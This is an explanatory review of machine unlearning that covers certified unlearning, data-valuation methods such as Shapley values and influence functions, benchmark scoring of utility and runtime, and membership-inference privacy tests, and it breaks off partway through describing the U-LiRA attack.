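# Value-weighted and uniform deletion in machine unlearning: how they are measured and how to compare them fairly

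## What do machine unlearning, data value and uniform deletion mean?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most early work responded to a legal problem, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", but erasing someone's record from a database does not change any model already trained on it.

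Retraining a model without the deleted data removes that data's influence but requires a full training run, so researchers look for updates that need less computation. Most of these updates treat every deleted example alike. Some recent methods first estimate each example's data value, which is how much it contributed to the model's performance, and then unlearn some examples more strongly than others. Comparing the two approaches requires careful definitions, partly because "uniform", the usual word for the older approach, has two meanings.

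### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

Let D be the training data and A the training algorithm, so that A(D) is the original model. The forget set F is the part of D that the model should unlearn. The retain set, D∖F, is everything else. The retrained reference, A(D∖F), is a model trained from scratch on the retain set, and it is the standard for judging unlearning. An unlearning algorithm U starts from A(D) and is meant to produce a model similar to the reference with less computation than retraining.

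Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. A strict test therefore compares the distribution of models that unlearning might produce with the reference, the distribution of models that retraining might produce.

The retrained reference model can still get some of the deleted examples right. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of simple shapes, from which someone deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognizes the deleted circles because many other circles remain, but it gets the deleted star wrong because few stars remain. A model that had unlearned correctly would do the same, since unlearning has to remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A model that also failed on the circles would have lost too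 much.

Triantafillou and colleagues would call this task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Under these definitions, value-weighted methods do untraining, because they handle requests to delete particular records.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same distribution of models as retraining. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is easy when the "model" is just the sum of n numbers, because one subtraction deletes a number. The best-known exact method for larger models is SISA, described in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026). The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains a submodel on each, and combines the submodels' outputs. To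 delete examples, the developer retrains only the submodels whose shards contained them.

Exactness is rarely within reach for large models, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning". Most work is approximate: it adjusts the parameters of the existing model and accepts some distance from the reference. A typical adjustment comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They take a linear classifier with trained parameters θ and delete one example by a single Newton step:

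$$\theta^{-} = \theta + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's share of the training loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves around θ. The step gives exactly the retrained solution for least-squares regression but leaves a small error for logistic regression.

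An unlearned model can have parameters close to the retrained ones and still retain evidence of the deleted data. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which each training example affects exactly one weight. The weight is non-zero if the example was in the training data and zero if it was not. An approximate method may shrink the weight to a tiny non-zero number, which is very close to the retrained value, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the example was there.

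### Certified unlearning

Guo and colleagues therefore borrowed a stricter notion of closeness from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what an algorithm's output reveals about any one record. An unlearning algorithm U gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,F)\in T]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in T]+\delta$$

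$$\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in T]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),D,F)\in T]+\delta$$

This definition requires unlearning and retraining to produce any given kind of model with similar probability. The parameter ε sets a multiplicative margin and δ an additive one. For example, if ε is 0.1, δ is negligible and retraining produces a certain kind of model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce that kind between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

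To provide such a guarantee, Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that the Newton step leaves. From the start of training, they also include a random term in the loss that is large enough to hide an error of that size.

These inequalities also define differential privacy, which applies them to the training algorithm's outputs on every pair of data sets that differ in one record. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that certified unlearning instead compares unlearning with retraining, and does not require the original training to be private. A differentially private model satisfies the definition of certified unlearning without any update, since no single record had much effect on it. But a model can allow unlearning without being private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier is not private because it stores its training data,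 but deleting a record from it is trivial and exact.

Matching the reference also does not guarantee privacy in every sense. Anyone who sees a published sum before and after Alice withdraws can subtract one from the other to get her number, even though the new sum is exactly what retraining gives. Cohen and colleagues show that people who stay can lose privacy too. If a curator publishes the median of an odd number of entries and Alice, whose entry is above it, withdraws, the new median can reveal the entry of someone who never requested deletion.

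### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Data value starts from a different question, namely how good the model is with and without an example. Let v(S) be the performance, on a fixed evaluation set, of a model trained on the subset S of the training data. The leave-one-out value of example i is the performance that the model loses when that example alone goes:

$$v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$$

A positive value marks a helpful example and a negative value a harmful one, such as an image with the wrong label.

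The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine the n training examples arriving one at a time, with a new model trained after each arrival. Each example gets credit for the change in performance when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

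$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every group S that could already be present when i is added, and the binomial coefficient gives each group size the same total weight. This is the only formula that meets four conditions. An example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, and two examples that always contribute equally get equal values. If the performance score is a sum of several scores, each example's value is the sum of its values under those scores. The values of all the examples add up to the total gain in performance over having no data.

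Three training points are enough to show how far the two values can differ. Points a and b are duplicates, and c is useless. The model's accuracy is 0.7 if its training data include a or b (or both), and 0.5 otherwise. Removing any single point from the full set leaves accuracy at 0.7, so all three leave-one-out values are 0. For the Shapley values one goes through the six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from c |
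|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Whichever duplicate comes first collects the whole gain of 0.2, and each comes first half the time.

Deleting only example a leaves accuracy at 0.7, as its leave-one-out value predicts, whereas its Shapley value of 0.1 suggests a loss. Deleting both a and b lowers accuracy to 0.5. The Shapley values correctly add up to this loss of 0.2, while the leave-one-out values predict no loss. The accuracy lost by deleting an example depends on which other examples are deleted with it, so no single value per example can capture it.

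The pattern holds beyond three points. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyses data that fall into clusters of interchangeable points, where a cluster adds u to performance as long as at least one of its points is present. Each point in a cluster of n has a Shapley value of u/n. Its leave-one-out value is zero unless it is the only point in the cluster. Some researchers find the equal split unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) gives the example of a data packager who copies a creator's data set and receives half its value despite adding nothing.

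### A value belongs to a measure and an evaluation set

Both formulas contain v, so neither value is a property of the example alone. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A patient's record might matter a lot for predicting whether someone will develop heart disease and much less for predicting at what age. In their experiment with patients from 22 British health centres, the data from the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspected that the centre's patients were unusual, because age was the best predictor in the population as a whole, but the healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age.

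A point's value depends just as much on the evaluation set. Point c in the example above is useless for the chosen test cases, but adding cases that resemble c may well make its value positive.

### Nearest-neighbour Shapley values

Computing the exact Shapley value requires training a model on every subset of the data, and the number of subsets doubles with each new example. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate it by adding examples in random orders, stopping each order once further examples barely change performance. Even so, in *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia, Wu and colleagues could use this approach only with simple models and up to about a thousand examples.

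One kind of model escapes the problem. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking at the K training examples closest to it. Take one test case with the correct label y, measure performance as the share of its K nearest neighbours that carry this label, and number the N training examples from nearest to farthest. If N is at least K, the exact Shapley values follow from the farthest example inwards:

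$$\phi_N=\frac{\mathbb{1}(y_N=y)}{N},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{\mathbb{1}(y_i=y)-\mathbb{1}(y_{i+1}=y)}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With K = 1 and three examples whose labels are right, wrong and right, in order of distance, the values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The middle example has a negative value because it does harm whenever it is added after the farthest example and before the nearest, although its leave-one-out value is 0.

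Sorting the examples takes most of the computation, about N log N steps per test case. The values for separate test cases add up. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, later corrected how the performance measure treats subsets with fewer than K examples. The corrected values were better at finding mislabelled data on most of their data sets, so even a small change in v can matter.

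Researchers also use these values to estimate how much each example matters to other models. They turn each example into a list of numbers with a pre-trained network and apply the nearest-neighbour formula to those lists. The resulting values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, and they apply to the model that must unlearn the data only to the extent that both models depend on the same examples.

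### Influence and self-influence

An influence function estimates what removing an example would change, without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics to modern machine learning. They ask how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more in the training loss. Removing the example amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, so the same calculation, scaled, estimates the effect of removal. For a training example z and a test example t, the predicted rise in the loss on t is

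$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient of the loss on z measures how z affects the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain them, and the gradient for t converts the parameter change into a change in the prediction for t. The derivation assumes that training has fully minimized a smooth, strictly convex loss, which isn't true of deep networks. Koh and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits with logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, and found that its estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

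This is nearly the same as the Newton step. Guo and colleagues point out that their deletion update is the influence function of the deleted example on the parameters, so the same calculation can both measure an example's effect and remove it.

Influence always has a target. When the target is the training example itself, the result is self-influence, also called the memorization score:

$$\Pr_{h\sim A(D)}\bigl(h(x_i)=y_i\bigr)-\Pr_{h\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}\bigl(h(x_i)=y_i\bigr)$$

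The score for example i is the chance that a model predicts the example's training label after training on it, minus the chance that it does so without training on it. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", a model that trained on it may well answer "chair", while a model that didn't almost certainly won't, so the score is close to 1. A typical cat photograph with the right label scores close to 0, because a model can learn to classify it from the other cat photographs.

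Data value for test accuracy is an average over an evaluation set, and it can be zero for an example that affects the model. For instance, the duplicates a and b each have a leave-one-out value of zero, although the model depends on having one of them. Effects can also cancel when an example helps with some test cases and hurts with as many others. The mislabelled cat may change the model's answer for that one photograph and for nothing in the evaluation set, so its value would be zero while its self-influence is near the maximum.

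Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how common such local effects are. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, each time using a random 70% of the training data. For every training image, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. Of the 50,000 training images, 18,099 had a memorization score above 0.25. They found only 1,015 pairs in which one of these memorized images raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. So at least 17,000 memorized images had no effect of that size on any test image of their class.

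Smaller effects add up, so memorized images do have value as a group. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, removing the 32% of images with the highest memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. But for most memorized images, the clearest trace of training by far is in the model's answer for the image itself, which a value based on test accuracy does not measure. This matters for Data Value-Weighted Unlearning (DVWU), a method that He, Yang and Chang (2025) propose in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, because it makes no parameter update for a deleted example of zero value.

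### Two senses of "uniform"

The "uniform" in that title refers to weights. He et al. write unlearning as a new training problem, which is to find the parameters that minimize the loss on all the data minus a weighted sum of the losses on the deleted examples, with each weight between 0 and 1. Uniform weighting gives every deleted example a weight of 1. This leaves only the loss on the retain set, so conventional unlearning and retraining have the same target solution. Even with equal weights, a deleted example with a large gradient moves the parameters more than one with a small gradient.

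In uniform sampling, the experimenter chooses the forget set by drawing training examples at random, each with equal probability. This choice is part of the test's design and does not determine how the unlearning method treats the examples.

A benchmark can use value to weight the deletions without using it to choose the forget set, or the reverse. It might draw 1,000 examples at random and unlearn them with value-based weights, or pick the 1,000 most memorized examples and unlearn them all with weight 1. A result from the first set-up is weak evidence about the second. Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing random images lowers accuracy less than removing memorized ones because most random images are easy and add nothing that the remaining data lack. A random forget set will therefore consist largely of examples that hardly affect accuracy, so weighting them by value can do little to preserve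 it.

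## How do benchmarks measure utility loss and runtime?

Utility is how well a model performs its task after unlearning. For a classifier, researchers usually report retain accuracy, the share of the retain set that the model labels correctly, and test accuracy, the same share on new examples. Most also report accuracy on the deleted examples, called forget accuracy, as a sign of forgetting. Each number can be read as a raw score, where higher is better, or as a gap, the distance in either direction from the retrained reference.

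### Raw accuracy and the gap to the retrained reference

The two readings can rank methods in opposite orders. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, trained an image classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They then deleted slightly more than half of its training images at random and compared several unlearning methods. NegGrad raises the model's loss on the deleted images. SalUn trains the model on random labels for those images, but changes only the half of the weights that matter most for them. ReGUn, their own method, moves the model's predictions on deleted images towards its average predictions on unseen images of the same classes. The results, in percent, were:

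| Model | Test accuracy | Gap in test accuracy | Forget accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 47.95 | 0 | 48.34 | 0 |
| Original model | 61.20 | 13.25 | 99.99 | 23.58 |
| NegGrad | 61.19 | 13.24 | 99.99 | 23.61 |
| SalUn | 47.77 | 0.18 | 59.57 | 5.36 |
| ReGUn | 45.57 | 2.38 | 48.21 | 1.37 |

NegGrad's test accuracy is more than 13 points higher than SalUn's, but its gap from the retrained reference is also larger by about as much. This is because NegGrad's update changed almost nothing, as its forget accuracy shows. The retrained reference is less accurate than the original model because it had fewer than half as many images to learn from, so a model that keeps those 13 points is almost certainly still using what it learned from the deleted images. Accuracy above the reference therefore misses the target, as does accuracy below it. A surplus usually indicates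 incomplete unlearning and a deficit usually indicates damage, but a small surplus proves little because extra training on the retain set could also produce one.

The last column averages the gaps in retain accuracy, test accuracy, forget accuracy and the success rate of a membership inference attack. SalUn matches the reference almost exactly on test accuracy, but its forget accuracy is 11 points too high, so its average gap is about four times ReGUn's.

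When the forget set is small and random, it hardly matters whether a benchmark reports raw test accuracy or the gap from a reference model retrained without the deleted data. When Mirlach and colleagues deleted about 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the retrained reference reached 94.34% test accuracy and the original model 94.20%. The choice matters more when the forget set is large or its examples are valuable, because deleting them lowers the reference's accuracy. A value-weighted method that preserves the original model's accuracy would then score better on raw accuracy but worse on the gap.

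### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

In 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held its first competition on unlearning, which drew 1,121 teams. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe the task and the results. The organizers trained a model to guess a person's age group from a photograph of their face. Teams submitted code to make it unlearn the photographs of certain people, about 2% of the training data, without seeing the data themselves. The score was

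$$F\times\frac{\text{retain accuracy of unlearned model}}{\text{retain accuracy of reference}}\times\frac{\text{test accuracy of unlearned model}}{\text{test accuracy of reference}}$$

F, the forgetting quality, is an empirical estimate and provides no guarantee. The organizers ran each submission 512 times and compared the outputs with those of 512 retrained models. For each deleted photograph, they estimated ε, the parameter from certified unlearning that describes how easily one can tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Each photograph received a number of points that halved with every 0.5 increase in ε, and the organizers averaged these points over the forget set.

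Because the score is a product, strong forgetting can't fully make up for lost accuracy. If a method halves both accuracies, its score is a quarter of its F. The submission with the highest F in the later analysis removed 99% of the model's weights and lost the most when the organizers adjusted for utility.

The organizers meant the two ratios to penalize accuracy below the reference, but the formula doesn't cap them at 1. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment above, the original model's test accuracy would multiply its score by 1.28. Its poor forgetting would keep the total low, but between two methods with equal F, one that exceeded the reference accuracy would outscore one that didn't. The effect was probably small in the competition, where the forget set was small and the original model already had a test accuracy of 96.43%.

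The organizers treated runtime only as a limit and gave no extra credit for finishing faster. They wanted methods that took no more than roughly 20% of retraining time, and a valid submission had to process all 512 models within eight hours, or about 56 seconds each.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tested whether the gap in forget accuracy could replace F, which takes a lot of compute to calculate. It could not, because several methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. Two models can classify the same share of deleted photographs correctly but differ in which ones they get right or how confident they are. Gaps in retain and test accuracy have the same limitation.

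The thorough version of this evaluation repeats the comparison 20 times with 1,024 fresh models of each kind, which requires 20,480 retrained models. Most of the versions that need less compute gave the same ranking. The competition used the one that needs the least, which started all 512 runs from a single original model and underestimated one of the leading methods.

### How Deep Unlearn ranks methods

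A result on one data set may not carry over to another, so Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared 18 methods, seven of them from the competition, on nine combinations of data set and model. For each combination, they deleted a random 10% of the training images and repeated the test on ten original models with different initial weights.

To measure utility, they divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the reference's on each of the retain, forget and test sets, then add up how far the three ratios are from 1. A ratio of 1.02 counts against a method as much as 0.98 does. On CIFAR-100, the original model's test accuracy is close to the reference's, with a ratio of 1.02, but its forget accuracy is 98%, compared with 55% for the reference. Its total deviation is 0.85, compared with 0.05 for a model that continued training on only the retain set.

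Cadet and colleagues combine the nine cases by using a clustering algorithm to sort the methods in each case into best, average and worst performers, then counting how often each method is among the best. This avoids giving different ranks to methods whose scores are almost equal. Masked Small Gradients, a competition entry that resets the weights with the smallest gradients and retrains the rest gently, tied for first on accuracy, placing in the best group in eight of the nine cases. It also tied for first on resistance to a membership inference attack.

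The count doesn't show how badly a method does in its weaker cases. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, Masked Small Gradients reached only 38% test accuracy, compared with 55% for the reference. This put it in the middle group, but a far smaller shortfall would have put it there too. Cadet and colleagues also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method did better on both accuracy deviation and attack resistance. Masked Small Gradients was never on it, while a method that tied for third on accuracy deviation was on it four times. The competition's winner came fourth on accuracy deviation and fifth on attack resistance. Which method is "best" therefore depends on the data sets and the rule for combining their results.

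Cadet and colleagues measure runtime by dividing the seconds needed for retraining by the seconds needed for unlearning on the same machine. With ResNet-18, Masked Small Gradients was on average 5.3 times as fast as retraining. The fastest of the leading methods, which transposes some of the model's weight matrices and then trains on the retain set, was 10.6 times as fast. A high speedup doesn't guarantee utility, since gradient ascent on the forget set was 40 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-100 but left the model with a test accuracy of 24%.

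### TOFU's utility score

A language model has no single accuracy, since it can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark around 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They train a language model on all 200 and then apply unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

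To measure utility, they use questions at three distances from the deleted material: about the remaining invented authors, about real authors, and about the world in general. On each set they take three measures:

- The first is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length or for the alternatives in a multiple-choice question.
- The second is ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's own answer.
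- The third comes from the truth ratio R, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer. The utility measure is 1 − R, or zero if R is above 1.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single low number pulls this mean down sharply. If eight numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.48, so good answers about invented authors cannot make up for a loss of general knowledge. TOFU compares models with the retrained reference only in its separate measure of forgetting, so a model that exceeds the reference on these nine numbers gets a higher overall score.

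TOFU allows the computation needed for unlearning to grow only in proportion to the number of deleted examples, so a request for 20 authors may take ten times as much computation as a request for two. This rules out methods whose computation depends on the size of the whole training set, but a slow method can still qualify because the rule sets no limit in seconds.

### MUSE and OpenUnlearning

MUSE, short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, covers the removal of news articles and books. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside TOFU. MUSE measures utility by the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions about knowledge that should remain. Its scalability criterion tests how well a method works as the forget set grows. This differs from runtime because a method might take the same time per example and still ruin the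 model once the forget set is large enough.

OpenUnlearning is a shared code framework for the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the last of which covers hazardous knowledge. Dorna and colleagues used it to compare eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. Because unlearning often makes a model answer questions about deleted authors with gibberish, they added a classifier that detects such answers as a second utility measure. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility scores, each between 0 and 1.

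Three of the eight methods show how much depends on the type of mean. SimNPO trains the model to disprefer the deleted answers. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the deleted text. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The ordinary averages in the last column follow from the three published scores:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
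|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

GradDiff comes last of the eight on the harmonic mean but would come second on the ordinary average. It forgets far more than the reference, which makes their outputs easy to tell apart and gives GradDiff a very low privacy score. The harmonic mean suits the purpose better here, but the score still doesn't measure distance from the target. The reference itself gets only 0.58, since a retrained model can still answer some questions about deleted authors. Dorna and colleagues found that another ranking scheme gave a very different order, and left open which scheme is ideal.

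### Do the benchmarks measure progress?

In a 2025 position paper, Thaker and colleagues call benchmarks for language-model unlearning "weak measures of progress" and argue that the scores give too optimistic a picture. Some of the evidence concerns forgetting. Dorna and colleagues cite one experiment in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold, and another in which storing the model's weights at lower precision brought back knowledge that had seemed gone.

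The utility scores are also open to doubt. TOFU tests the retain set with the same questions that the model saw in training, so a good score may partly reflect memorized wording. Dorna and colleagues therefore use paraphrased questions. They also tested how well common measures distinguish 30 models that know a set of facts from 30 that don't. When one model is picked at random from each group, the model that knows the facts scores higher 95% of the time on the truth ratio but only 79% of the time on ROUGE. ROUGE probably does worse because long answers share stock phrases, which a model can reproduce while getting the fact wrong. That test concerned forgetting, but a third of the numbers in TOFU's utility score are ROUGE scores.

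Dorna and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They write that the popular benchmarks may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning, and that the division into forget and retain sets needs scrutiny. They test the measures and publish more than 450 models that others can use to do the same.

Feng and colleagues separately object that such evaluations can be inconclusive, either because the test itself gives the model information or because the result depends on the chosen task. For example, if an unlearned model answers correctly after brief training on the deleted text, it may have retained the knowledge or just learned it. Dorna and colleagues use a control that helps with this problem. They train the retrained reference on the same text and compare how fast the two models improve. The result suggests that some knowledge remained only if the unlearned model improves faster than the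 reference. This control does not address dependence on the task.

### What changed in 2026

Some new papers still use the old measures. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports TOFU's harmonic mean of nine numbers. Mirlach and colleagues use the average gap, which was already common for image classifiers, and also report a version limited to test accuracy and attack success, so that retain and forget accuracy cannot dominate the result.

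Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, made larger changes to the evaluation of models that answer questions about images. Before scoring any method, they checked that the original model had memorized the forget set, that the scoring program recognized correct answers, and that the training code worked as intended. These checks caught serious errors. The popular collection MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split leaves copies of about half the deleted questions in the retain set. When the model didn't see the answer options, a lenient scoring program gave an untrained model's answers 87% against the correct letters and 84% against wrong ones.

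They then score each model by its distance from the retrained reference, which is the sum of the gaps in forget and retain accuracy. For one of their models, they compared six methods at three learning rates, which set the size of each update step. At the highest rate on MMBench, ranking the methods by lowest forget accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by distance, because aggressive updates made the model fail on both deleted and retained questions. At each of the three rates, a different method was closest to the reference. The results of a comparison at a single learning rate may therefore depend more on the rate than on the methods.

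Khan and colleagues also include the original model as a do-nothing baseline, which shows whether unlearning brought a model closer to the target. Across all their tests, 170 unlearned models kept a retain accuracy of at least 70%. Of these, 132 moved closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 moved further away in their internal activations. They acknowledge that their distance measure weights forget and retain accuracy equally by choice and ignores what happens inside the model. It also leaves out accuracy on new examples, the utility that most users would notice.

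### What runtime figures count

A published runtime usually covers one update on one machine, with settings already chosen. Mirlach and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their runtimes cover. They time the unlearning phase on a single graphics card, report the median of 15 runs, exclude all validation, and consider one deletion request at a time. They include preparatory steps that belong to the method, such as SalUn's search for the most relevant weights.

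Even within these limits, two figures may not be comparable. An "epoch" is one pass through a data set, but methods use different sets. When Mirlach and colleagues set aside 10% of the images for deletion, the retain set was eight times as large as the forget set, so an epoch over it would take about eight times as long. They therefore based every iterative method's budget on the forget set. Speed-up ratios such as those in *Deep Unlearn* reduce the influence of hardware but depend on the retraining recipe. Training the reference model for twice as many epochs makes every unlearning method appear twice as fast.

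Tuning is often the largest omission from reported runtimes. Cadet and colleagues ran 300 trials per method for each combination of data set and model, and their runtime figures do not include these trials. If a trial takes about as long as the final run, tuning a method that is 5.3 times as fast as retraining takes as long as about 57 retrainings. Their tuning also requires a retrained reference model, because they chose the settings that brought the unlearned model closest to it. A developer who already had the retrained model would not need to unlearn. Dorna and colleagues avoid part of this problem by tuning only on forgetting and utility measures that do not need a reference model.

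A developer could tune once and reuse the settings, spreading the computation used for tuning over later requests. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this works only if a method performs predictably on new forget sets and data sets. They also point out that unlearning has no purpose if checking the unlearned model takes more computation than retraining. Mirlach and colleagues, for example, train four additional models on the retain set just to run their membership inference attack.

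Runtime figures also don't measure how much data the developer must store. The methods in the competition and in *Deep Unlearn* could use the retain set, the forget set and a validation set, so the developer has to keep all the training data available. Other methods need saved checkpoints or gradients from the original training. ReGUn needs images that the model never trained on, and it runs faster if the developer stores the model's predictions for them. For Tiny-ImageNet, that means 9,000 images with 200 probabilities each, or 1.8 million numbers. These predictions take little space, but the 9,000 images can't be used for training. Value-weighted methods must also calculate the data values, and the update time alone doesn't include that calculation.

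## How do benchmarks measure privacy after deletion?

Privacy tests check whether someone with access to an unlearned model can tell which examples the developer deleted. Most are membership inference attacks. The attacker receives an example that is equally likely to come from the forget set or from data the model never trained on, looks at the model's output, and guesses where the example came from. If unlearning worked as well as retraining, the outputs for the two kinds of example would look alike, so the attacker would be right half the time.

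A low attack success rate is evidence of privacy only if the attack is strong. The common tests differ greatly in strength, and the strong ones take far more computation.

### Accuracy on the forget set

The weakest test involves no attacker and compares the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with that of the retrained reference. It requires at least one retrained model and one pass over the forget set. The unlearned model's accuracy should match the reference rather than be as low as possible, because an extreme error on an ordinary photograph shows that something unusual happened to that photograph.

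Methods with similar gaps from the reference can still differ greatly in how well they forget, as the organizers of the NeurIPS competition found. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on CIFAR-10. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with its original predictions on the forget set and to keep them on the retain set. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Their forget accuracies were 7.5 and 7.75 points from the reference. But an attacker who accepted false alarms on 1% of unseen images could identify 8.5% of the most exposed deleted images after SCRUB and 22.8% after GA+.

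### A simple classifier on losses

A model usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on unseen ones, and a simple attack tests whether this difference remains after unlearning. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version. The evaluator collects the unlearned model's losses on the forget set and on equally many unseen examples, trains a logistic regression on half of them to tell the two groups apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. The ideal accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The attack takes almost no computation because the logistic regression is the only extra model it requires.

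Other versions need a few more training runs. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains shadow models, which stand in for the target model, on known data. A classifier learns from the shadow models' outputs to distinguish examples that were in the training data from those that weren't, and the attacker then applies it to the unlearned model.

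The 50% ideal assumes that the deleted and unseen examples are otherwise alike. If a benchmark deletes unusual photographs and compares them with typical unseen ones, a classifier can separate the groups by difficulty alone, even when it is applied to the retrained reference model. Some evaluators therefore run the same attack on the reference and use its success rate as the target. Any test that selects its forget set by data value needs either this precaution or unseen examples selected the same way.

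The main weakness is that the classifier applies the same rule to every example. Suppose an odd photograph has a loss of 4 in models that never saw it and a loss of 2 after unlearning. The gap is large, but both losses are higher than those of most photographs, so the classifier labels it "unseen" either way.

### How 51% can hide near-certain identification

Averaging over examples causes a separate problem, even for an attacker with a better rule. Take 1,000 photographs, of which the developer deleted 500 and never used the other 500. For 20 of them, ten in each group, the model's output depends so strongly on past training that the attacker is right 99% of the time. For the other 980 the attacker can only toss a coin. The overall success rate is

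$$\frac{20\times 0.99+980\times 0.5}{1000}\approx 51\%$$

The accuracy of random guessing on 1,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. An evaluator would therefore see no sign of a problem, even though the people in the ten exposed deleted photographs have almost no privacy.

Looking only at the attacker's most confident guesses can reveal privacy leaks that average accuracy hides. An attacker who says "deleted" only when nearly certain correctly identifies about 9.9 of the 500 deleted photographs (2%) and mislabels about 0.1 of the 500 unseen ones (0.02%). Guessing would produce equal rates, so the attacker does about a hundred times better than chance. Privacy researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 1%, alongside average accuracy.

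### U-LiRA

Hayes and colleagues built a stronger attack, U-LiRA, by adapting the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA to unlearning. It has a separate rule for each example:

1. Train many shadow models on data that include the example, then unlearn it from each.
2. Train equally many shadow models without the example.
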